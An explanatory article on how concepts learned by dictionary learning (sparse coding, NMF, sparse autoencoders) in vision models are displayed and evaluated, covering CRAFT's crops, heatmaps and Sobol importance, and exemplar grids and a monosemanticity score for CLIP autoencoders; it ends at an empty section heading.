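# How Visual Concepts Learned by Dictionary Learning Are Displayed, and What the Displays Show

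## Why a learned concept needs a picture

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe each item in a data set as a sum of a few ingredients, called atoms. These methods learn the full list of atoms, called a dictionary, from the data. The data can be photographs or a neural network's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each stage, or layer, of the network produces as it processes an image. Researchers who apply dictionary learning to activations hope that each atom will stand for a concept, meaning a visual property that a person could name, such as "blue feathers". The methods don't name the atoms, so people usually decide what each one stands for by looking at pictures.

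### Atoms that are themselves images

The early work on sparse coding needed no special pictures. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether one principle could explain how cells in the primary visual cortex respond to light. They took ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and wrote each patch I as a weighted sum of atoms φ₁, φ₂ and so on:

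I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

The weight aᵢ is the activation of atom i in that patch. Their algorithm lowered an objective function with two terms, the squared difference between the patch and the weighted sum of atoms, and a penalty on the activations. The penalty is smaller when a few atoms are strongly active than when many are weakly active. "Sparse" refers to this preference for few active atoms. For each patch, the algorithm found the best activations with the atoms held fixed, and after every hundred patches it adjusted the atoms to reduce the remaining error. After about 400,000 patches, it had a stable set of 192 atoms, with an average squared error of 10 per cent of the images' variance.

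Each atom has 256 numbers, one per pixel, so Olshausen and Field could print all 192 atoms as small grey squares, with white for positive values and black for negative ones. Most of them are short stripes of light and dark, each with its own position, angle and scale.

They also showed the system single bright spots, one position at a time, and recorded how strongly each atom responded. The resulting maps closely resemble the printed atoms but don't quite match them, because the pressure to keep few atoms active makes each one more selective. What an atom adds to an image and what activates it are separate facts, but for image patches they are similar enough that one picture can show both.

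### From pixels to tokens

No such printout exists inside a network. Many current vision models are vision transformers, which cut an image into squares and give each square a vector, called its patch token. For instance, the SigLIP encoder in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into squares 16 pixels wide, which gives 196 patch tokens. Many transformers add a CLS token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image rather than any one square. Older convolutional networks also produce a grid of vectors, one per position, which can be used in the same way as patch tokens.

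In each layer of a transformer, the tokens exchange information through self-attention. A patch token from a late layer still has a position in the grid, but it may therefore contain information from anywhere in the image.

A token in the mid-sized version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, is a list of 768 numbers, none of which is the brightness of a pixel. An atom learned from such tokens is also a list of 768 numbers, and it would look like noise if printed as grey squares. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that researchers can often link an atom in a language model to words, but atoms in a vision model have no such direct link, so people have to supply the meaning by hand.

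### The factorisation

Stack the activation vectors as the rows of a matrix A, one row per token or image. Dictionary learning looks for two smaller objects whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ ZD

Each row of D is an atom. Each row of Z holds the activations of all the atoms for the matching row of A. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that several existing concept extraction methods solve this same problem and differ only in the constraints they place on Z and D. K-means clustering lets each row of A use only one atom. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the atoms to be at right angles and allows negative activations, so atoms can cancel one another.

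Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of Z and D to be zero or more. Atoms can then only add to one another, so they tend to represent parts of things rather than whole templates with corrections. The usual algorithm starts from random non-negative matrices and multiplies each entry by a non-negative ratio, so no entry can change sign. For Z, the ratio is each entry of ADᵀ divided by the matching entry of ZDDᵀ, and D has a similar rule. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, proved that updates of this kind never increase the squared error. The constraint adds little error in practice. On the penultimate layer of ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.57 for NMF, against 0.54 for PCA and 0.66 for k-means. CRAFT, a tool for explaining image classifiers, also uses NMF.

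A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to produce Z. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a standard version. With x for one row of A and z for the matching row of Z, its encoder and decoder are:

z = ReLU((x − b)W + c)

x̂ = zD + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W holds the encoder's weights, and b and c are learned offsets. (With the offset b, the factorisation describes A after subtracting b from each row.) Training adjusts all of these together with D to make the following loss small:

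‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

This has the same two terms as the 1996 objective, an error and a penalty on activity, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained one of these on DINOv2 with 32,000 atoms, allowing eight active atoms per token. A trained SAE computes the activations for a new image in one pass through the encoder, whereas NMF has to solve for them while holding D fixed.

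### A worked example

Suppose tokens had only two numbers, and the dictionary held two atoms, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). One patch has the vector (2.2, 1.6). Activations of 1 and 2 reproduce it exactly:

1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

In matrix form, A is the single row (2.2, 1.6), Z is (1, 2), and D has the two atoms as its rows. All the numbers are non-negative, so this is also a valid NMF solution. Both atoms have length 1. SAE training commonly fixes the length because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty on activations by making the atoms longer and the activations smaller, without changing the sum.

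An encoder with zero offsets can recover these activations. For the first atom it needs the weights (1, −0.75), which give 2.2 − 1.2 = 1, and for the second (0, 1.25), which give 2. (A real SAE would return slightly less, since its loss penalizes large activations.) The weights that detect the first atom differ from the atom itself. The atom points only along the first coordinate, but the encoder also has to use the second coordinate to subtract the second atom's contribution to the first coordinate. This is the difference Olshausen and Field saw between their atoms and their spot maps. D describes what an atom adds, while the encoder determines what activates it.

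### Superposition

The example also shows why researchers use atoms when a network already has individual units, its neurons. If each coordinate is a neuron, both atoms contribute to the first neuron, so a reading of 2.2 on it could come from many different mixtures. Real neurons behave like this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one is called monosemantic.

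A possible cause is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, and these directions overlap. The overlaps cause little interference when few concepts are present at once. Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, so the hypothesis may not explain every case. It does explain why dictionaries are so large. DINOv2's 768-dimensional activation space can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, and the dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull* has more than forty times as many atoms.

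A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is overcomplete. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), the sequel to the 1996 paper, studies this case for image patches. With an overcomplete dictionary, a patch can have more than one exact decomposition. If we add a third atom, (0, 1), to the example, the same patch also equals 2.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1). The SAE's activity penalty favours the original decomposition, since 1 + 2 is less than 2.2 + 1.6. But that preference is built into the method, and the patch vector provides no evidence that the network works that way.

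The problem is worse when the dictionary itself has to be learned, because many dictionaries fit the same activations about equally well. Rocchi and colleagues note that small changes in an SAE's size, sparsity or training can produce a very different one. A good fit also doesn't make the atoms understandable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three vision models and three image collections, and every SAE reproduced at least 89 per cent of the variance in the activations. They then used a language model to propose a concept for each atom from captions of image regions, and to predict from that concept where the atom would be active. The average correlation with the true activations stayed below 0.5 for every SAE and did not track the standard quality measures. The captions may be partly responsible, because they lose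 visual detail. Still, no established metric can currently replace looking at pictures of a concept.

A concept may not correspond to a single atom. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known ingredients, some of them circles and spheres that need several directions each. A standard SAE spread these across many atoms and recovered about 53 per cent of an ingredient's variance, while methods that learn atoms in groups recovered 93 to 97 per cent. A picture of one atom may therefore show only part of a concept.

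### Four displays and four questions

Researchers use four main kinds of picture to give an atom a visible meaning.

- Exemplars are real images, or crops of them, that activate the atom strongly.
- Heatmaps are coloured overlays on an image: an activation map marks the positions where the atom is active, and an attribution map estimates which parts of the input contributed to its activation.
- Feature visualisations are synthetic images, which a program makes by adjusting pixels until the atom responds strongly.
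- Edited images show what changes when someone raises or lowers the atom's activation; Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, make them by shifting patch tokens along the atom and passing the result to a decoder that turns tokens back into pixels.

Each of these displays gives evidence on some of four questions about an atom, and the answers can differ for the same atom, so no single display gives a complete picture of it.

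**Which inputs activate the atom?** Exemplars are the most direct evidence, but they show only the strongest activations within one collection of images. The choice of exemplars also depends on how the researcher combines many patch activations into one score per image. Ranking by the maximum favours images with one small, intense spot, while ranking by the average favours a weaker response spread over a large area. Even if every exemplar is a blue bird, the atom may stand for blue, for feathers, or for the two together.

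**Where in the image is the atom active?** For an atom learned from patch tokens, Z contains one activation per square of the image. An atom learned from CLS tokens has no positions, so any heatmap for it requires a further calculation.

An atom can be active in one square of an image because of something in another, since self-attention moves information between squares. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes atoms that are active everywhere except on a particular object. Finding the cause requires tracing the computation back to the input, or changing part of the image and seeing whether the activation changes.

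**Does the model's output depend on it?** An atom can be strongly active without affecting the output. Suppose a classifier in the two-number example computes its score as 0.8 times the first coordinate minus 0.6 times the second. The patch scores 1.76 − 0.96 = 0.8. If we remove the second atom, which had the larger activation, the vector becomes (1, 0) and the score is still 0.8. Exemplars and activation maps cannot show this. To find out, researchers have to change the atom's activation inside the model and run the remaining layers. Stevens and colleagues change one activation in z, rebuild the token and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen atom differs between the two runs. A changed prediction shows that the atom matters for that output, but not which visual property the atom stands for, as Gu and colleagues stress. If a classifier's prediction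 of a bird's species changes, the intervention might have removed the colour of the feathers or their pattern.

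## Crops and heatmaps for a chain saw classifier

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) combines exemplars and heatmaps with a measure of how much a classifier's output depends on each atom. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022; published at CVPR 2023) demonstrated it on a ResNet-50 trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. One of their main examples is the class "chain saw".

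The paper's figure for the chain saw class shows six atoms, each with a handful of crops from photographs. Based on the crops, the paper suggests that the atoms represent the saw's engine, its blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Only the first two are parts of a chain saw. The other four could be evidence that the classifier relies on, since people wearing jeans do use chain saws on trees, or they could be ordinary surroundings that NMF found because they occur in so many of the photographs. The crops would look equally clear in both cases, so they can't show which is true.

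### From photographs to crops

CRAFT starts with the images that the classifier labels "chain saw", correctly or not. Keeping only the correctly labeled images would hide the classifier's mistakes. In their code release, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) recommend at least 500 images per class.

The program cuts crops from these images, enlarges each to the network's usual input size, and runs it through the network up to a late layer. It then averages that layer's activations over all positions to get one vector per crop. These vectors form the rows of A, and NMF approximates A by ZD. Fel, Picard and colleagues learned 25 atoms per class.

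To display an atom, the program sorts the crops by their activations for that atom, which form one column of Z, and shows the highest-ranked ones. DEEL's *CRAFT*, the software documentation from the research project behind the method, gives defaults of 20 atoms, crops 64 pixels wide and ten crops per atom. Crops this small would make it hard to identify an atom that responds to a whole scene, such as a person felling a tree.

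The idea of cutting images into pieces came from an earlier method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) ran it on 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 images from each. ACE divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Large segments can contain whole objects, and small ones can contain textures. Because the classifier accepts only full rectangles, ACE enlarges each irregular segment and fills the rest of the frame with grey. It then uses k-means to group the segments' activation vectors into 25 clusters, keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each, and discards clusters that are too small or come from too few images.

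A saw blade on plain grey looks unlike the training photographs, so the network may be responding partly to the grey or to the cut edge. CRAFT avoids this by using complete rectangular crops with nothing filled in. Fel, Picard and colleagues also point out that modern classifiers commonly train on crops, so a crop should resemble their training inputs. But a crop of the blade also includes whatever surrounds it.

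K-means has to put a segment showing a hand on an engine into one cluster, while NMF can give the same crop a positive activation for both the hand atom and the engine atom. ACE also cannot measure how much information it loses when it discards segments. With NMF, the loss can be measured by putting ZD back into the network in place of A.

### Splitting an atom that mixes concepts

Sometimes the crops for an atom seem to show two or three unrelated things. Fel, Picard and colleagues attribute this to the choice of layer. They argue that a classifier gradually merges the activations of images from the same class so that it can separate the classes at the final layer. Different concepts within a class would then merge too, though they may still be separate in an earlier layer.

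If a user cannot make sense of an atom, CRAFT takes the tenth of the crops that activate it most, computes their activations at an earlier layer, and runs NMF on those activations alone. For example, if the crops for the chain saw "vegetation" atom showed both grass and bark, the second factorisation might return one atom for each, and the user could split either again. The "recursive" in CRAFT's name refers to this repeated splitting. The user decides when to split an atom by looking at the crops, so two users could end up with different atoms for the same classifier.

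To test whether splitting helps, the researchers recruited 73 volunteers, 36 who worked in machine learning and 37 who did not. Each volunteer saw sets of five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different atom. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The non-experts found 61 per cent of the intruders for the original atoms and 67 per cent for the narrower ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.043). The experts found 70 per cent and 75 per cent, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

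In a second task, volunteers saw a crop that belonged to both a narrower group and its parent group, and chose the group that suited it better. They chose the narrower group about three quarters of the time. The second factorisation had put the crop in that group because it resembled the others there, so this result is weaker than it looks. It confirms that people find the smaller groups more uniform, but the classifier may still treat grass and bark as the same thing when it makes its decision.

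### Tracing an atom back to the pixels

A heatmap is easy to make when the dictionary comes from individual positions in the image, as it does in ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation), another predecessor of CRAFT. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) takes the network's last feature map, a grid of vectors, and makes every position a separate row of A, so each position has its own activation for each atom. ICE stretches each atom's grid of activations over the image, rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, and highlights everything above 0.5. Because of the rescaling, even an atom that is barely active in an image gets a highlighted region.

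Fel, Picard and colleagues object that ICE would count grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as separate concepts. But ICE puts the vectors from all positions into one matrix with one shared dictionary, so it would separate them only if the network represented grass differently in the two places.

CRAFT averages over positions before it factorises, so Z has one number per crop and no information about location. Its heatmaps are therefore attribution maps. Many attribution methods need a gradient, which is the rate at which the atom's activation would change if the pixels changed slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, routinely handles the network's own layers by working back through them one at a time.

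The difficulty is the last step, from the activation vector a of the photograph to the atoms' activations z. With the dictionary D fixed, z is the solution of an optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖a − zD‖² subject to z ≥ 0

A solver finds z by repeating an update until z stops changing, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. Dropping the non-negativity constraint would give a formula, but it would allow negative activations, and the heatmap would then describe a different z. Backpropagating through every repetition of the update would be possible but would take a lot of computation.

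Implicit differentiation avoids both problems by working from conditions that the solution has to meet. They involve a second vector μ, which also has one entry per atom:

(zD − a)Dᵀ − μ = 0

μᵢzᵢ = 0 for every atom i

z ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for the problem. The first line defines μᵢ as the rate at which the error would grow if atom i became slightly more active. The second line requires either μᵢ or zᵢ to be zero. If an atom is active, its μᵢ is zero, so a slight change in its activation would not reduce the error. An inactive atom stays at zero because raising its activation would not improve the fit.

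Write the left-hand sides of the two equations as one function, F(z, μ, a), which equals zero at the solution. When a pixel changes and a shifts a little, z and μ have to shift by just enough to keep F at zero. This requirement gives a system of linear equations for the gradient:

∂(z, μ)/∂a = −(∂F/∂(z, μ))⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

The calculation uses only the solver's final answer, not the steps that led to it. Fel, Picard and colleagues had to write their own solver because the usual software library does not return μ. They derived the gradient for the full factorisation, in which D can also change, but D stays fixed for a new photograph, so the equations above are enough. Multiplying the result by the network's gradient gives the effect of each pixel on each atom.

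An atom's heatmap can depend on which other atoms are active in the same photograph, as the two-number example from the previous section shows. The atoms were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vector (2.2, 1.6) gave them activations of 1 and 2. Both atoms are active, so both entries of μ are zero. The gradient of the first atom's activation is (1, −0.75), the same weights that an encoder needed to detect this atom, and the gradient of the second atom's activation is (0, 1.25). For the vector (0.5, 1), the best fit without negative activations uses only the second atom, at 1.1. The first atom's gradient is then zero, so a gradient-based heatmap for it would be blank, and the second atom's gradient changes to (0.6, 0.8).

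For the chain saw heatmaps, CRAFT passes these gradients to Grad-CAM, an attribution method for convolutional networks. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of each channel (one coordinate of the vectors in the grid) over all positions, multiplies the channel's activations by this average, and adds up the channels. If it uses the layer that NMF factorised, the heatmap has the same coarse grid as ICE's, seven by seven squares in a ResNet-50 at the usual input size. The two methods' heatmaps may then be more alike than one would expect from how they are derived. CRAFT also works with methods that need no gradients and instead alter parts of the image, solving for z again each time.

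By default, the current software colours only values above the 90th percentile of each heatmap, so the size of a coloured area partly depends on this cut-off. The colours show what contributed to the atom's activation, not to the score for "chain saw".

### How far the class score depends on an atom

Neither the crops nor the heatmaps use the layers after the factorised one, so both would look the same even if the "jeans" atom had no effect on the classifier's output.

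CRAFT estimates the dependence with total Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a calculation's output varies with its inputs. For each atom it draws a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the atom's activation by it. It rebuilds the activation vector from these weakened atoms, runs the remaining layers, and records the class score Y. After many such draws, it estimates the index of atom i:

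Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | every M except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator measures how much the score varies when only atom i changes, averaged over the possible settings of the other atoms. Dividing by the total variance turns this into a share, which includes atom i's interactions with other atoms. If the blade raised the score only when the engine was also present, the joint effect would be counted in both atoms' indices, so the indices can add up to more than one.

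In the two-number example, the second atom added nothing to the classifier's score of 0.8. With the random weakening, the score becomes 0.8 × M₁ whatever the value of M₂, so the Sobol index is 1 for the first atom and 0 for the second.

Because the index is based on variance, an atom that strongly lowers the score for "chain saw" gets as high an index as one that strongly raises it. The index is also calculated from scores on rebuilt activations, which lack whatever NMF failed to reproduce.

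ACE uses an older measure called TCAV, which moves each image's activation vector slightly towards the concept and measures the share of images whose class score rises. TCAV depends on the classifier's gradients, which Fel, Picard and colleagues consider too noisy in large networks. To compare TCAV with the Sobol ranking, they removed atoms in order of importance and tracked how fast the class score fell, using 100,000 images and five repetitions. The score fell faster with the Sobol ranking, and it also rose faster with that ranking when they added atoms back in order of importance.

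Even with the older measure, Ghorbani and colleagues found that a concept's importance could be hard to guess from pictures. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van but had little importance for that class. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers checked contained a jersey. Asphalt and jerseys are equally easy to recognise, so a viewer who saw only the segments would have had no reason to think their importance differed.

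### Whether the pictures help people

CRAFT's main experiment with people follows a design from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). Participants study images, each shown with the classifier's prediction and an explanation of it. They then try to predict the classifier's output for new images without any explanation. The utility of an explanation is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who studied the same images without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped.

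There are three tasks, each with two possible answers:

- **Husky or wolf:** the classifier relies on the background, snow or grass, and participants have to discover this.
- **Leaves:** the classifier sorts leaves by features that untrained people don't know.
- **Kit fox or red fox:** the classifier gets half of the images wrong, and participants have to anticipate its mistakes.

Fel, Picard and colleagues recruited online workers and gave each person one task with one kind of explanation: ACE, CRAFT's crops alone, or the crops with heatmaps. Everyone went through three rounds of five study images and seven test images. The researchers report 84 participants for the husky task after screening, 87 for the leaves and 79 for the foxes, with 22 to 32 people in each group, but the group sizes for the husky task add up to only 76. The scores for ordinary heatmaps and for people without explanations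 come from an earlier experiment by Colin and colleagues, which had about 30 people per condition, so comparisons with those scores are between people recruited at different times.

| What participants studied | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uninformative heatmap (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap for the class | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
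| Grad-CAM heatmap for the class | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, crops and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT did best on the husky task. By the last round, participants who had studied its crops and heatmaps correctly predicted 95.5 per cent of the outputs, against 62.9 per cent for people without explanations. The crops alone did about as well as Grad-CAM, and adding CRAFT's heatmaps improved the score further. On the leaf task, the full version of CRAFT beat the best ordinary heatmaps by only 0.02, which is too little to mean much with groups of this size.

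None of the explanations helped people predict the fox classifier's outputs. People who had studied CRAFT's crops and heatmaps predicted about 52 per cent correctly, barely above chance, while people with no explanation managed about 60 per cent. Fel, Picard and colleagues conclude only that the task needs more work. One plausible reason is that the fox classifier's mistakes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from fifteen images, whereas the husky classifier follows a simple rule about the background, which a few crops of snow can convey.

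The studies of ACE and ICE tested something easier, whether people could recognise an atom's concept at all. In ICE's experiment, Zhang and colleagues had 157 people match a highlighted region to one of five atoms, each shown with five exemplars. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, participants were right 74 per cent of the time with NMF, 66 per cent with k-means and 38 per cent with PCA. NMF's lead over PCA was significant in all three settings they tried, but its lead over k-means was significant in only one. In ACE's experiment, 30 people picked the odd one out of six segments 99 per cent of the time. Participants agreed less about what the segments in a group had in common. When they described a group in one word, on average only 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym of it.

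### Labels and later work

Fel, Picard and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of CRAFT. They write that some groups of crops are hard to label and "might induce some confirmation and selection bias". Their opening example, in which a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, shows how this could happen. The researchers thought the crops for the two most influential atoms looked like dirt and ski pants, and they explained that people often wear ski pants to shovel snow. The explanation is convincing, but the ski pants crops might fit "bulky fabric" just as well. A viewer who wants to know why the model classified an astronaut as a shovel has a reason to prefer "ski pants".

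The display is selective because the viewer sees about ten crops from the top of a long list, all from images in one class. The "jeans" crops don't show what else would activate that atom in photographs of other classes.

The researchers also ran CRAFT on a ResNet-50 with random weights. For "chain saw", the three most relevant atoms grouped the crops mainly by colour. The researchers count this as a successful check because the trained network's atoms look very different. But NMF can therefore produce groups with an obvious visual theme even from an untrained network, so a consistent set of crops is only weak evidence that the network has learned a concept.

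NMF is not guaranteed to have a unique solution, and *CRAFT* offered little evidence on whether its atoms would reappear if someone repeated the analysis. In later work from 2023, Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured this by factorising different subsets of a class and comparing the atoms. On a ResNet-50, NMF scored 0.14, where lower means more stable, compared with 0.38 for PCA and 0.08 for k-means. They also proved that in the penultimate layer, several simpler importance measures, such as removing one atom at a time, achieve the best possible scores on three standard tests, so the more elaborate Sobol calculation has no advantage on those tests in that layer.

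The same researchers calculated importance separately for each image, which revealed differences that a single ranking for the class would not show. For the class "espresso", foam mattered most in some images, and latte art or the cup's handle in others. They published such displays for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a website called Lens.

CRAFT chooses its atoms only to reproduce the activations, so the classifier may make a different prediction when given the rebuilt activations. *FACE* (2025) adds the model's predictions to the training of the factorisation so that the atoms preserve them too.

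CRAFT has two further restrictions that matter more with current models. It requires non-negative activations, but vision transformer tokens generally contain negative values. It also learns a separate dictionary for each class, so the "vegetation" atom for chain saws and a similar atom for lawn mowers could be the same direction without anyone noticing. An SAE accepts negative activations and can learn one dictionary from images of every kind, as the SAE in *Into the Rabbit Hull* does for DINOv2. Its encoder also works with ordinary backpropagation, whereas CRAFT needs implicit differentiation.

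## Grids of the strongest images for CLIP

The most common display for an SAE atom is a grid of the images that activate it most, often sixteen of them. Researchers usually choose these images from a whole collection, not from a single class as in CRAFT. Many of these grids come from research on CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. Its developers trained the two encoders together on captioned images so that an image and its caption would get similar vectors.

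An early SAE for CLIP, from 2024, has an atom whose sixteen strongest images are all connected with Italy. One shows Italian writing, and another, of a dog, has a watermark from a website ending in ".it". Several show ambulances, a side effect of searching ImageNet. The grid makes a fairly abstract concept visible, but its contents depend on several choices that the viewer can't see.

### Choosing the images

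A grid can only show images from the collection that was searched. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on ImageNet photographs and searched the ImageNet training set, which has about 1.2 million images, for exemplars. If an atom stands for something that ImageNet lacks, the grid will show the closest images in ImageNet instead.

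Each image needs a single score before a program can rank it. Most of the SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained on CLIP use the CLS token. An image has only one of these, so the atom's activation can serve as the score. An SAE for patch tokens gives one activation per square, and the researcher has to combine them, for instance by taking the maximum or the mean. Suppose that two images have only four patches each, and that an atom for yellow has these activations:

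| Image | Patch activations | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street with a yellow traffic light | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Field of yellow flowers | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ranking by the maximum puts the street first, while ranking by the mean puts the field first. The difference grows with the number of patches. The CLIP model in this research divides an image 336 pixels wide into 576 patches. If the traffic light covers four patches with an activation of 8 in each, the mean is 32/576, or about 0.06. An image with an activation of only 0.1 in every patch would rank higher. Ranking by the maximum avoids this, but it can produce a grid in which the shared detail is too small to find without a heatmap.

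A grid of sixteen images shows less than one per cent of the training images that activate the average atom in one of the SAEs. This SAE has 12,288 atoms, of which about 20 are active in any one image, so the average atom is active in roughly 2,000 training images. Pach and colleagues found that ten atoms in this SAE have fewer than sixteen activating images, too few to fill a grid.

Pach and colleagues also checked whether different atoms had the same exemplars. Among about 75 million pairs of atoms, only 20 shared more than half of their combined images. They take this as evidence that the atoms stand for different concepts. But ImageNet has more than a thousand images of a typical class, so two atoms for the same breed of dog could have grids with no images in common.

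The grid also leaves out the weaker activations, which are far more numerous, but a researcher can sample those too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows CLIP atoms with images from the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of activation. If an atom stands for parrots, the images at the 50th percentile should still show parrots, perhaps smaller or partly hidden ones.

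### The monosemanticity score

Looking through thousands of grids takes a long time, so Pach and colleagues devised a score that estimates how similar an atom's activating images are. It uses every image in a collection, with more weight for stronger activations, because no fixed number of exemplars suits both a common atom and a rare one. The calculation for one atom has four steps:

1. A separate image encoder, normally DINOv2, turns every image into a vector. The similarity sₙₘ of images n and m is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
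2. The atom's activations are rescaled to run from 0 for the weakest image in the collection to 1 for the strongest. The rescaled activation of image n is ãₙ.
3. Each pair of images gets the weight rₙₘ = ãₙãₘ, so a pair has a large weight only if both images activate the atom strongly.
4. The monosemanticity score is the weighted average of the similarities, over all pairs of different images:

MS = Σ rₙₘsₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ

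Suppose an atom is active in only three images of a collection. Two show parrots, with rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8, and the third shows a telephone, with an activation of 0.2.

| Pair | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1 and parrot 2 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.720 |
| Parrot 1 and telephone | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Parrot 2 and telephone | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.032 |

The products add up to 0.772 and the weights to 1.16, so the score is 0.772/1.16, or about 0.67. The plain average of the three similarities is 0.4. If the telephone activated the atom as strongly as the first parrot, the score would drop to 0.38. Images that don't activate the atom have a weight of zero in every pair, so they don't affect the score.

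The encoder in the first step determines which images count as similar. The Italian atom might score badly because a dog, an ambulance and a page of text look nothing alike, even though they fit a single concept. A low score can therefore mean either that an atom mixes several concepts or that it represents one concept whose images look different.

### CLIP's neurons and the SAE's atoms

Pach and colleagues compared the neurons of CLIP with the atoms of SAEs trained on the same layers. These were Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the activations from small subsets of the dictionary as well as from the whole dictionary. The following scores are for the last layer, which has 768 neurons. Pach and colleagues report the average and worst scores in their appendix.

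| Units | Number of units | Best score | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP neurons | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE atoms | 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| SAE atoms | 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| SAE atoms | 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| SAE atoms | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

Even the SAE with no more atoms than the layer has neurons scored much higher than the neurons, and about 90 per cent of its atoms outscored them. Adding atoms raised the best score, but a larger dictionary also has more chances of a high score. The average score peaked at 3,072 atoms and then fell. An atom can score close to 1 if only two nearly identical images activate it, so the perfect score in the largest dictionary may be a poor measure of the dictionary as a whole.

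Limiting the number of active atoms had a stronger effect on the average, raising it from 0.07 with 50 active atoms per image to 0.16 with 20 and 0.37 with one. The SAE with one active atom had more uniform atoms, but it reproduced only 31 per cent of the variance in CLIP's activations, against 75 per cent for the SAE with 50.

The CLIP neurons all have very similar scores. The best and the worst both round to 0.01, and the average is 0.0135 in all five layers tested. The rescaling in step 2 probably explains this. An SAE atom has an activation of zero for most images, so those images don't count toward its score. A CLIP neuron has a positive or negative value for nearly every image, so after rescaling most images end up somewhere in the middle of the range and keep a substantial weight.

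A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a collection has 1,000 images, 16 of which show parrots. Any two parrot images have a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.01. An SAE atom has an activation of 1 for the parrots and 0 for everything else, so its score is 0.9. A neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 for the parrots and 0.5 for everything else. The two would have the same grid, but the neuron's score is 0.011 because almost half a million other pairs outweigh the 120 pairs of parrots.

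The score mainly detects whether a neuron is always active, so the gap between 0.01 and 0.9 doesn't prove that the neurons' strongest images are unrelated. Some CLIP neurons do have mixed grids, and Pach and colleagues show one whose grid includes both mobile phones and rulers. A neuron that is always active is harder to interpret even when its strongest images are coherent.

The size of the gap also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model, the Matryoshka atoms still scored higher than the neurons in the last layer, averaging between 0.54 and 0.62 compared with 0.48. Scores from different encoders are not comparable.

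### Agreement with human judgement

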